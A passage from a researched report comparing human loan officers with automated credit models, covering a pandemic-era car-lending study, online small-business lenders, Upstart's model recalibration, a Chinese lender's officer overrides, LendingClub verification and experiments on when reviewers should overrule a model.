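The same alarming figures also led officers to gather useful soft information. Liu built a model to imitate each officer using only the recorded facts, and treated the part of each decision that the model could not reproduce as soft information. This part may include mood and inconsistency, but it predicted repayment, most strongly for borrowers with an alarming figure. An officer who sees a sudden drop in cash flow can call the borrower and ask what happened. Liu's results therefore suggest narrowing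 people's task to investigating unusual figures, while a model weighs the recorded facts.

The 38% gain comes from a simulation, since no borrower received a loan that the model had sized. Liu also had repayment data only for approved applicants, so the study does not measure wrongful denials by officers or the model. An article about another lender, republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), is less favourable to automation. That lender's officers added value despite their biases, even though it had an automated model with more than 700 data points on each borrower.

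### What the car lender's profit leaves out

The car experiment can't settle the question of wrongful denials either, because refused applicants again left no repayment record. The software did not make far fewer loans than the officers, so its higher earnings did not come just from being much stricter. But it could still have refused many good applicants whom officers would have approved, while approving others in their place. Researchers could partly check this by following refused applicants' credit files to see how many got a car loan elsewhere and repaid it.

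Indarte also warned that algorithmic lending can widen racial disparities. Jansen and colleagues later compared dealerships by the share of Black, Asian and Hispanic workers in their area and found no clear sign that the software made fewer loans where these shares were higher. This is weak reassurance, because a dealership's location is a poor indicator of a buyer's race.

Data on individual borrowers give a better test. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The platform's model overestimated the credit risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers, so Black borrowers got relatively favourable prices and women did not. Including race and gender in the model would correct both errors, but lenders exclude them to comply with fair-lending laws.

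The size of the profit gain may not carry over to other lenders or periods. Indarte asked whether competition would erode the gain once rivals adopted similar software. Soft information may also matter more in small-business lending than in car loans. The US economy grew throughout the experiment, so the experiment did not test the software in a recession. *When Models Fail* examines automated car lending during the Covid-19 pandemic.

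Higher average profit does not rule out a rare software fault like the one at Wells Fargo. The car lender's method could help find one. A lender that automates every decision can't easily tell whether a fall in its approval rate comes from faulty software or weaker applicants. If officers judge a random share of applicants, weaker applicants should lower both the officers' and the software's approval rates, while a software fault lowers only the software's.

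In the earlier invented example, a misread income field cut the approval rate from 70% to 60%. If weaker applicants had caused the drop instead, officers judging 400 applications from before it and 400 from after it would almost always approve fewer of the later group. The officers would have to work from original documents, as in an audit. With the car lender's profit gap of 2.7 points, having officers make 5% of the loans would cost about $1.35 for every $1,000 lent, plus their pay.

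## Automated car lending when the pandemic changed the economy

The US economy grew throughout the randomized experiment in which software beat loan officers at judging car loans. In March 2020 the pandemic closed businesses, and millions of people paused their debt payments. Sarah Khoei, a researcher at the University of Kentucky, argues in *When Models Fail* (2025) that human underwriters judged car loans better than software did in these conditions. It is a job-market paper, which doctoral students write when applying for academic posts, and it covers a single shock. Its estimates favour the human underwriters but are imprecise, and some are implausibly large.

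### Why past loans can mislead a model

A lending model goes wrong when borrowers default at a different rate than past borrowers with similar records did. If a recession only brings more applicants with weak records, the model can still assess their risk correctly. The software may be working as designed even when its predictions are wrong, so the tests that would have caught Wells Fargo's fee error would not detect the problem.

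Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 700 have defaulted at a rate of 5%, and those with a score of 680 at 8%. A payment pause then lifts many people from 680 to 700 without improving their finances. If they make up half of the applicants at 700, that group will default at a rate of 6.5%, but the model will still predict 5%. The lender will discover the error only when the borrowers default.

Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis of credit scores during the pandemic. Scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who paused their mortgage payments, compared with seven points among those who did not, because credit reports treated the skipped payments as if borrowers had made them. The CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic* also links higher scores to payment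 relief, as well as to the pause on student loan payments and government cash transfers.

It is less clear how badly the higher scores misled lenders. Kowalik, Liu and Wang argue in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that scores rose mainly because people used less of their credit card limits, and that too few people were on payment relief to explain the overall increase. Someone who has paid down card debt may be a safer borrower, at least for a while. The credit bureau TransUnion studied people on relief whose scores had risen and found that they performed much like other borrowers, according to CUInsight's *18.7 million U.S. consumers in financial hardship programs experienced an increase*. TransUnion sells credit data, so it has an interest in that result.

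Models can also fail without a pandemic. RegReport's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders (especially fintechs)* (2020) describes a study in which mortgage models predicted later loans poorly, both during the housing boom of the early 2000s and at other times. Training the models on data from a wide mix of economic conditions solved part of the problem, but a lender can do that only for conditions it has already seen.

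### Comparing borrowers on either side of a credit-score line

US lenders that bundle car loans into publicly traded securities must report details of each loan, including whether a person or software underwrote it. Khoei studied 4.45 million of these loans, made for new cars between 2018 and 2022. Software underwrote about 84% of them. Some lenders, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, automated almost all of their underwriting, while people underwrote more than half of the loans at Nissan's finance company.

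Lenders that use both methods send mostly the harder applications to people, so comparing all automated loans with all human-reviewed ones would be misleading. Khoei looked for credit scores at which the automated share of decisions jumped. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it rose by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719 but more likely to get a decision from software, so if defaults also change abruptly at 720, automation is a plausible cause. Khoei then compared the change in defaults at these scores before and after the pandemic began, which removes any difference that stayed constant.

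The method magnifies small differences. In the adjusted data, crossing a line raised the automated share by only about 6 to 8 percentage points. If the share rises by 6 points and the default rate rises by 0.6 points, the method attributes all the extra defaults to the 6 loans in every 100 that moved from people to software, so it estimates that automation raised those loans' default rate by 10 points. It magnifies chance variation in defaults by the same factor.

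The table gives Khoei's estimates in percentage points. The 95% ranges follow from the reported test statistics.

| Default within | Extra defaults on automated loans before the pandemic | Change in that gap after it began | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 3.6 | −0.7 to 7.9 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 9.1 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | 14.3 | 2.5 to 26.1 |

None of the gaps before the pandemic was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish Khoei's conclusion that people and software had performed equally well. At 36 months, automated loans could have done anywhere from about 11 points better to 15 points worse than loans decided by people.

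The estimates for the pandemic look too high. Khoei's summary figures imply that about 0.6% of the later loans near the lines defaulted within 24 months, down from about 2.1% of the earlier ones. Software approved about 41% of the later loans. Even if every default had been on an automated loan, about 1.5% of automated loans would have defaulted, so the 9.1-point estimate can't describe automated loans in general. It applies only to the few borrowers who got a decision from software because they scored just above a line. Even there, an increase of 9.1 points would account for nearly all the defaults above the lines. Near these lines, the software may well have done worse than people, but probably by much less than the table suggests.

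### Larger effects among poorer and riskier borrowers

Khoei also compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods, adjusting for borrowers' credit scores, incomes and other factors. After the pandemic began, default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 months and 2.6 within 36 months. The rise was mostly among poorer and riskier borrowers. The relative rise in 12-month defaults was 2.6 points larger for people with below-median credit scores than for those above the median, and 0.8 points larger for people with below-median incomes. Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates relative to the others, by an average of about 0.4 points.

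In the randomized experiment, software had its biggest advantage with low-scoring, indebted borrowers. Khoei's result suggests that this advantage can reverse in a crisis, when a borrower's past record becomes a poorer guide to whether they will keep their job.

But defaults at fully automated lenders can rise relative to those at other lenders even when no model gets worse. Across Khoei's sample, the share of borrowers defaulting within 24 months fell from about 4.0% to about 1.7%, perhaps partly because of government relief. Before the pandemic, the rate was 5.2% at the lenders using both methods and 1.3% at the fully automated ones. If relief had halved defaults everywhere, the rate would have fallen by 2.6 points at the first group and 0.65 at the second. The fully automated lenders would then appear to have done 1.95 points worse, almost exactly what Khoei estimates. The same effect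 could make the damage look concentrated among risky borrowers, because their default rates were higher to begin with. Khoei's adjustments for score and income should remove part of this effect, but comparing percentage changes in default rates would be a better test.

### What the underwriters did differently

After the pandemic began, the loans that people approved near the credit-score cutoffs became smaller than the automated ones and covered less of the car's value. Khoei reports that people also chose shorter terms, but that difference could be due to chance. The estimated differences are again implausibly large, with automated loans about 69% larger than human-approved ones.

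If the direction is right, underwriters may have reduced defaults by lending less to each borrower rather than by picking better borrowers, since smaller loans are easier to repay. A lender could get some of the same benefit by setting a lower loan limit in its software, without retraining the model or having anyone read individual files.

Khoei believes that underwriters discounted inflated credit scores and expected layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. That is plausible, but the data do not record why underwriters decided as they did. Higher interest rates on automated loans may explain a little of the default gap. Khoei's dissertation, *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets* (Najafzadeh Khoei, 2026), finds that each percentage point of interest raises car-loan defaults by 0.41 percentage points. Near the lines, rates on automated loans rose by an estimated 3.3 points relative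 to rates on loans decided by humans, which would add about 1.4 points to defaults.

The gap between automated and human loans later narrowed. Khoei takes this as a sign that lenders had retrained their models on newer data, which they could not do until enough pandemic borrowers had repaid or defaulted. But the economy was also recovering, so old records may have become more informative again.

### Too few trained reviewers

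Khoei reports that lenders moved only 2.6% of loans from software to people, although it would make sense to send people more applications if they judge loans better in a crisis. Khoei suggests that lenders had too few trained staff. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones need months or years to develop judgment and learn a lender's policies. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters at all. Khoei cites research showing that mortgage lenders also struggled to add loan officers during the pandemic.

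However, the 2.6-point estimate seems to mean the opposite of what Khoei reports. The regression measures how the automated share changed at fully automated lenders relative to lenders using both methods. Fully automated lenders could not move loans to people, so their share should have stayed at about 100%. A relative fall of 2.6 points then means the other lenders automated more. This is consistent with the summary figures for Nissan and Volkswagen, whose automated share of loans near the lines rose from about 28% to 41%.

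A staff shortage could still be part of the explanation, because software may have decided the applications that underwriters had no time to read. Inflated scores could also have increased automation. If a lender automates a larger share of decisions above a score of 720, a general rise in scores means that people review fewer applications just when scores have become less reliable.

A hypothetical lender receives 40,000 applications a month and refers 10% of them to ten reviewers, who each judge 20 a day. If it refers 30% in a crisis, it needs 30 reviewers, or its ten reviewers must each judge 60 applications a day. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each application from 24 minutes to eight, which leaves little time to phone an employer. The lender might do better to have its reviewers study a sample of applicants from the worst-hit industries and then change the rules for everyone.

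### Whether automation erodes expertise

Khoei warns that lenders who rely solely on automation risk losing the human expertise they need in a crisis. In their 2021 slides, Jansen and colleagues cited the same risk as a reason to study automation. Neither study measured whether underwriters' skill declines when software takes over their work.

The evidence better supports a simpler claim, that a lender without reviewers can't quickly get them. But that claim is about how many trained reviewers a lender has, not whether they have kept their skill. The underwriters at Nissan and Volkswagen judged applications throughout the period, so their results aren't evidence about underwriters who had stopped doing so.

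Long experience might not have helped much either, since no underwriter had lent through a comparable pandemic, and experience had not made Liu's loan officers in China less biased. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same past applications, including some from a recession, to underwriters from lenders with different levels of automation and comparing their decisions with what the borrowers later did.

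### Online lenders that stopped lending

Automated lenders can also respond to a crisis by refusing almost everyone. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studied a platform that connects small US businesses with online lenders. Applications more than doubled at their peak in March 2020, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by late March, loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak.

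An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021; revised 2022), estimates that an applicant's chance of an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. Lenders answered applications at least as fast as before, so they had not run out of processing capacity.

The two versions give different main explanations. In the 2025 paper, it is model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Lenders barely changed their terms, even for businesses more exposed to the pandemic, and did not shift credit towards applicants with high scores. Ben-David and colleagues infer that lenders kept using their old models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped.

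The earlier version mostly blames a shortage of money. Online lenders don't take deposits, and many depend on credit lines or on selling their loans to investors. Those that made the riskiest loans generally dropped out first. More cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom lenders with looser standards turned down, the reverse of what would normally happen. Doubts about the applicants alone can't easily explain this.

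Both explanations may be partly right. Banks had both deposits and loan officers, so their experience can't show which one let them keep lending to small businesses. By stopping altogether, the online lenders avoided approving loans that would have gone unpaid, but they also refused many businesses that would have repaid.

### When many lenders share a model

If one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, she can try another, but this helps less when both use the same model. Suppose each of five lenders has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse her in one case in 100,000. If they share one model and apply the same cut-off, all five will refuse her in one case in 10.

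*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, is the main theoretical paper on this problem. In their model, firms choose from the same pool of job candidates. Even if an algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than each firm could by itself, the firms can make worse choices overall when they all use it, because they all make the same mistakes. This can happen without an economic shock, but the paper does not measure how often it happens in lending.

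Evidence from lending is thin. Many lenders use the same credit scores, so the distortion from payment relief affected all of them, even those with different models. On the small-business platform, some applicants got offers from cautious lenders after other lenders had turned them down, which shows the value of variety. The lenders withdrew at nearly the same time, but this does not show that they shared a model, since the pandemic hit all of them at once.

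Upstart, a US company, is a clear example of a shared supplier of lending models. Upstart (2025) reports that more than 100 banks and credit unions use its technology, and that software handles over 90% of the loans from start to finish with no involvement from its staff. An error in its models could therefore affect borrowers at many lenders. But a shared supplier can also learn from more loans than a small credit union can, and correct an error for all its customers at once.

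### A model that reacted too strongly

Upstart's models adjust to recent economic signals, which should help with the slowness that Khoei describes. In the third quarter of 2025 they cut approvals and raised interest rates. The share of loan enquiries that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to Upstart's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The company attributed the change mainly to a brief rise in its estimate of economic risk, and said it saw "no material deterioration" in consumer credit.

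Dave Girouard, then chief executive, told analysts that the model was "maybe overreacting", according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, said that some of the reaction came from measurement error. If the same share of enquiries had become loans as before, there would have been about 69,000 more loans. This figure is not a count of wrongful denials, because some applicants turned down offers with higher rates, the company's marketing had changed the mix of applicants, and some of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

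A model that reacts quickly has to rely on a small number of recent loans. Suppose 2% of a group of borrowers normally default each month. With 1,000 borrowers, chance alone will typically move the observed rate by about 0.44 percentage points, so a random rise in defaults could easily look like a downturn. Averaging over 12 months cuts that noise to about 0.13 points, but a real change would then take a year to show up in full.

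Girouard also said, "we don't overrule the model." This is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because Gu said the mistake was visible only in hindsight. People intervened later by changing how the model measures economic risk. Upstart expected the change to halve the unwanted monthly swings in its lending.

The episode also led an investor to sue Upstart in April 2026, alleging that its Model 22 had overreacted to negative economic signals and so reduced approvals and revenue (Bloomberg Government, *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks*, 2026). Upstart still regularly recalibrates its model to the economy. In December 2026, it estimated that economic conditions were raising defaults on its loans to 49% above their long-run baseline (Upstart, 2026).

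## A Chinese lender that removed its loan officers and brought them back

From 2016 to 2020, loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, decided who got a loan. Software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the software has recommended a decision and a loan officer has made the final one. In *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study from April 2026, Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao examine 18,490 loans that the lender made in 2024. They estimate that officers slightly increased the lender's profit on average but reduced it on 43% of the loans.

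### Why the officers returned

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the lender brought back its loan officers. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, and growing competition pushed it to seek a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

An interest rate cap limits how much a lender can charge for risk. Ignoring other costs, a lender that loses half the principal on each default breaks even at an interest rate of about 21% if 30% of its borrowers default, and at about 33% if 40% do. Under a 24% cap, it must refuse the riskier group unless someone can pick out the applicants who are safer than their files suggest.

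Neither reason was that the model had assessed borrowers badly, and the study does not compare the lender's profits before and after the change. Bringing officers back is therefore weak evidence that full automation had failed. It also can't show whether officers lose their skill when software takes over, because the lender hired experienced officers from other financial institutions instead of rehiring its former staff. It does show that a lender without loan officers can hire some, at least while other lenders still train them.

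Pressure to lower interest rates has since grown. Caixin Global's *China Caps Borrowing Costs Charged by Micro Loan Companies* (2026) reports that micro-loan companies' total charges are capped at 24% and must fall to about 12% by the end of 2027. The Zhejiang lender's officers charged an average of 14.5% in 2024, so if the new limit applies to it, even its average rate will be above the 2027 limit. Similar rules for consumer loans will exclude tens of millions of high-risk borrowers from formal credit, according to Caixin Global's *China Tightens Grip on Consumer Lending Platforms to Force Down Interest Rates* (2026).

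### A recommendation and a half-hour meeting

An applicant applies online or at a branch with help from a customer officer, an employee who finds borrowers and collects their information. The model adds over 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and records of personal spending. Its methods include gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model then recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests a credit limit, an interest rate and a term.

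The lender assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer can change the terms or override the recommendation and must write down the reasons. An approved applicant gets a line of credit and draws on it four times on average.

Across the sample, officers raised the average limit from about 127,000 yuan to 162,000 (roughly $22,000), cut the average interest rate from 18.2% to 14.5%, and extended the average term from 17 months to 25. About 61% of the loans went to applicants the model would have refused.

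People at other lenders may depart from the model less. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a bank whose managers adjusted a scorecard's risk ratings of commercial loans. An algorithm could predict their final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers appeared to use less discretion over time, possibly because they increasingly over-relied on the scorecard or because it improved.

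### Borrowers the model would have refused

The Zhejiang overrides provide rare data on how people repay after a model has recommended refusing them. In the whole sample, 2,977 borrowers (16%) were at least ten days late with a payment, which the lender counts as default. Even if all of them were among the roughly 11,300 overrides, about 8,300 overrides (74%) would have had no such delay. If the lender had followed the model, it would have wrongly refused those 8,300 borrowers.

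The lender might have set a looser cut-off for a model that had the final say. The officers also chose whom to approve, so these results don't show how the remaining refused applicants would have repaid. Nobody can calculate what share of the model's refusals the officers overturned, because, according to Chen and colleagues, Chinese privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping information about rejected applicants. Those rules would also make it impossible to audit old refusals, so a reviewer would have to check a random sample before the lender deleted the files.

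### Estimating what an officer adds

Chen and colleagues take the lender's actual profit on a loan, subtract the profit it would have made on the model's terms, and divide by the amount lent. They have to estimate the second profit because the lender didn't make the loan on those terms. They assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have drawn half as much and had the same default risk. Where the model recommended refusal, they assume the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

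Suppose the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 16% interest, and the officer approves 200,000 at 14%. The borrower draws 100,000 for a year and repays it, so the lender earns 14,000 in interest. The calculation assumes that on the model's terms the borrower would have drawn 50,000 and paid 8,000 in interest. The officer's contribution is the difference of 6,000 yuan, or 6% of the amount lent.

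But the model's limit would also have let the borrower draw the full 100,000. The lender would then have earned 16,000, and the officer's decision would have cost it 2,000. Making the same change in the paper's worked example turns a 2.4% gain into a loss of about 1%. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rises almost one for one with the credit limit, but officers may give higher limits to people who plan to borrow more.

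By this measure, the officers' average contribution was 0.21% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Their contribution was positive for 57% of the loans. After the researchers trimmed extreme values, contributions ranged from −23.6% to 11.4%. The amount by which officers raised the limit explains more than a third of the variation, so officers score well largely by lending more to people who repay.

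The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 yuan on the model's. The difference of 1,044 yuan (about $145) does not account for officers' pay. If this estimate is right, an officer who approved 792 loans, the average for 2024, would have added about 830,000 yuan that year, which would probably cover a salary.

### When officers helped and when they did harm

To identify soft information, three research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, and a language model trained on their labels sorted the rest. The table, based on figures from Chen and colleagues, shows how much an officer's contribution changed in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent.

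| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
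| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the model has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest approval hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
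| Just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All five forms of soft information helped. One officer, for example, noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. A model given only the rising debt could easily have misclassified the business as in trouble.

Agency conflict persisted even though loan officers had a model's recommendation. They did worse with borrowers from their own province, perhaps because they were more lenient. They also did worse when the customer officer worked in a remote area, where it is harder for loan officers to visit and check that customer officers are describing applicants honestly. The lender displays each officer's progress towards targets on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions.

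The evidence for algorithm aversion is less convincing. One officer told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But the largest effect in the table is for borrowers with other loans, whose files are more complex. Chen and colleagues reason that officers should defer to the model on these files, so poor results suggest aversion. Officers may instead have trusted the model as much as usual and found these files harder, as officers at the US car lender seem to have done with complex loans.

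Asking for documents the model has already processed is an even less reliable sign of aversion, since reviewers need them to catch misread fields. The effect is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers consider all twelve circumstances together.

The effect of the busiest hours, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon, may reflect haste more than fatigue, since officers start work at eight. The effect is also small. All twelve circumstances, together with the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, too little for a lender to predict which overrides will lose money.

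### Judging officers on the quality of their loans

Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, who received a fixed salary and a bonus. The number of approvals was an important target for their department. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

After the change, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, perhaps because officers looked harder for reliable information. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas shrank. But officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, which makes sense because half of their evaluation still depended on the number of approvals. Losses also grew during the busiest hours and in cases that the researchers associate with algorithm aversion. Officers who are held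 responsible for defaults may trust their own judgment more and tire themselves by checking more closely.

These differences may have other causes, because the policy applied to every officer at once and left no comparison group. Around the same time, the lender separated the loan officers' department from the one that finds borrowers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The study also excludes 6,791 loans from 2024 because some repayments were not yet due. This probably removes more loans from the second half of the year and leaves a sample of unusually short loans.

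### The dispute over default risk

Miao Liu, whose earlier study found that a model weighed recorded facts better than loan officers did, criticised the paper's estimates in a conference discussion. Liu's main objection is to the assumption that a borrower's default risk would be the same under the model's loan terms. If a smaller loan at a different rate doesn't change the risk of default, the model's terms add no information about that risk, even though the model is meant to assess it.

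In the earlier example, suppose the borrower cannot repay the 100,000 yuan and the lender loses 30,000. The calculation assumes a proportional loss of 15,000 on the model's smaller loan, so it puts the cost of the officer's decision at 15% of the amount lent. But if the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan, the lender would have earned 8,000 in interest, and the true cost would be 38%. The assumption therefore leaves out much of the harm when the officer's larger loan causes the default.

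The calculation may also leave out the benefit of the model's correct refusals, which matters because 61% of the loans were overrides. As described in the paper, it assumes the money goes to another borrower at an average interest rate, but it still bases the estimated repayments on those of the borrower the model would have refused.

Liu also pointed out that the sample contains only loans that officers approved. Applicants about whom officers learned something bad are missing, so favourable soft information may look more valuable than it is. According to the lender, officers rarely refuse applicants whom the model would approve. Liu suggested counting those refusals, and said the problem would be small if they made up less than 5% but serious at 20% to 30%.

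In the paper, Chen and colleagues accept that their estimates contain errors but argue that these errors are probably unrelated to soft information, agency conflict or fatigue. In their conference slides, they add that the assumption about default is more plausible for safer borrowers. They therefore repeated the analysis on the 15,513 loans without a default and got similar results, although business prospects, referrals and document requests no longer had a statistically significant effect.

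This is only a partial answer, because it removes the loans on which an officer may have lent too much. Liu proposed estimating how the risk of late payment varies with a loan's size, rate and term, then recalculating the profit under the model's loan terms. Chen and colleagues say that too few borrowers failed to repay their principal to allow a study of defaults, but 2,977 late borrowers should be enough to study late payment.

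They also tried a different interest rate for refused applicants, a fixed amount of borrowing and another form of regression. Four effects remained statistically significant in every version, though sometimes only narrowly. Results were better when there were explanations for lawsuits or odd cash flows, and worse with remote customer officers, officers who had fallen behind their colleagues, and borrowers who had other loans. The benefit of explanations agrees with Liu's earlier finding that soft information was most useful for borrowers with alarming figures. It is better supported than the average gain, which could be positive or negative depending on how much borrowers would have drawn.

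### Human checks at LendingClub

Researchers can avoid having to estimate profits on loans that were never made when borrowers are selected for review at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses data from 2007 to 2020 from the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for verification after its model had priced their loans. It compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who later defaulted, even after accounting for the model's own rates.

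Higher rates can also cause defaults. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016, which presumably changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They conclude that the increases mainly reflected risk the model had missed. In their account, reviewers also raise rates as a precaution, because underestimating a borrower's risk costs more than overestimating it.

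Much of the verification was not random, however. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* states that the company has verified 69.6% of its loans since 2008. It mainly targets applications with certain credit profiles, conflicting information or signs of fraud, and lists random selection as another reason. An applicant whose stated income looks too high for their job is more likely to be checked and may also be more likely to default. Unless the comparison isolates the random checks, some of the reviewers' apparent skill could come from the software that flagged these applications.

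Woo and colleagues believe people processed the same information differently from the model. But verification can also produce new information, such as payslips and tax records. LendingClub carries out some checks electronically, and it describes refusals and requests for more information, but not higher rates. It is therefore uncertain how much of the result comes from human judgment.

LendingClub is now automating part of this work. *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI* (McDonald, 2025) reports a pilot of AI for document checks that previously required manual review and could take more than 24 hours. If the software extracts the same facts as human reviewers, comparing its results with theirs would help show whether the reviewers contributed anything beyond those facts.

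### Who benefits from the review

At the Zhejiang lender, review appears to have helped many borrowers. Most would not have received a loan if the model had decided, and the officers' lower rates saved borrowers an average of about 3,600 yuan a year for every 100,000 yuan borrowed. Some of the reduction may reflect competition, since officers can cut a rate to keep an applicant from going to another lender. A cut made for that reason still saves the borrower money, but it does not mean the officer found an error in the model's assessment.

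The lender's profit does not reflect the full risk of a larger loan to the borrower. The lender usually recovers at least the principal, partly because its collection staff may pressure a late borrower through relatives and business associates. It can also sue, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. An override can therefore earn the lender a profit even when the borrower would have been better off without the loan.

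The benefit to the lender is clearer at LendingClub. If the higher rates matched real risk, they protected the lender and its investors from underpriced loans, but the verified borrowers paid more. Two applicants with the same profile could pay different rates because LendingClub had randomly selected only one for verification. More accurate pricing might let a lender offer safer borrowers better rates, but only if reviewers also reduce rates that the model has set too high.

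When a borrower explains a cash-flow problem to a reviewer, the borrower can get credit and the lender can earn a profit. To find out how often this happens, a lender would need to count the refusals its reviewers reverse and the rates they cut, then track its profit and those borrowers' late payments and contact with debt collectors.

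## Experiments on when reviewers should overrule a credit model

Loan officers at the Zhejiang lender did better when they could explain something odd in a borrower's file, but they still lowered profit on 43% of the loans. A lender therefore needs to know which overrides to encourage. Several experiments address this by changing what reviewers see and comparing their decisions.

### Two decisions on each loan

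*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm judged the same loan applications. Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. This let the researchers compare the evaluator's initial decision, the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision on every application.

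Evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they received the algorithm's recommendation with or without its reasons. In all four conditions, the joint decisions beat both the evaluators alone and the algorithm alone, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a summary by the journal editors who published the study. The effect of showing reasons depended on how much the evaluators knew about the applicant, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of Tian Lu, one of the three researchers.

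| | Without the algorithm's reasons | With the algorithm's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information | Better than either alone | Better than either alone, but by less |
| Rich information | Better than either alone | Better than either alone, and by more |

One possible explanation is that an evaluator with only a few facts has little to check the reasons against, so a plausible reason may persuade them to accept a wrong recommendation. With more facts, they can notice what the reason leaves out.

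Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from the few cases in which evaluators corrected it. Wrongful denials fell without a significant rise in wrongful approvals. Researchers can count wrongful denials if the lender makes the loans regardless of the evaluators' answers, or if the evaluators judge old loans with known outcomes.

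### When the model's reasons contradict its advice

The evaluators' best overrides came when the algorithm's stated reasons conflicted with its recommendation, which Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction. For example, a hypothetical scorecard recommends refusing anyone whose total is above zero, and the reviewer sees only the five factors with the largest effects. Long employment (−0.6), no missed payments (−0.5) and low debt (−0.4) lower the applicant's total. Two recent loan applications (+0.7) and a new address (+0.3) raise it. These five add up to −0.5, which points to approval. But 40 smaller, hidden factors add 0.9, so the total is 0.4 and the scorecard recommends refusal.

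The scorecard may still be right, since many small warning signs can add up to a real risk. But the refusal depends on data the reviewer can't see, which could contain a mistake, so the reviewer's time is better spent on this file than on one where all five factors point to refusal.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when it was inconsistent, and these disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. They also disagreed because they weighed information differently, but Wang and colleagues found that such differences did not improve the joint decisions. An evaluator who gives income more weight than the algorithm does will often disagree with it without being right more often. According to Lu, showing evaluators the reasons for the recommendations barely changed how many they overrode, and mainly helped them choose the right ones to override.

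The experiment varied the information and the reasons, but it did not control which files contained contradictions. The algorithm may have made more mistakes on the files where its reasons conflicted, in which case any prompt to look harder at those files would have helped. A lender could still use the finding, because software can search for contradictions and send those files to a reviewer.

### Why more overrides can mean more mistakes

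Wang and colleagues found a nonlinear relationship between disagreement and the value of working together, and Lu said that too much disagreement made decisions worse. This is because overriding a correct decision adds an error. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, at most 100 overrides can remove an error, and any others add one.

| Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
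| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| 200 | 70 | 130 | 160 |

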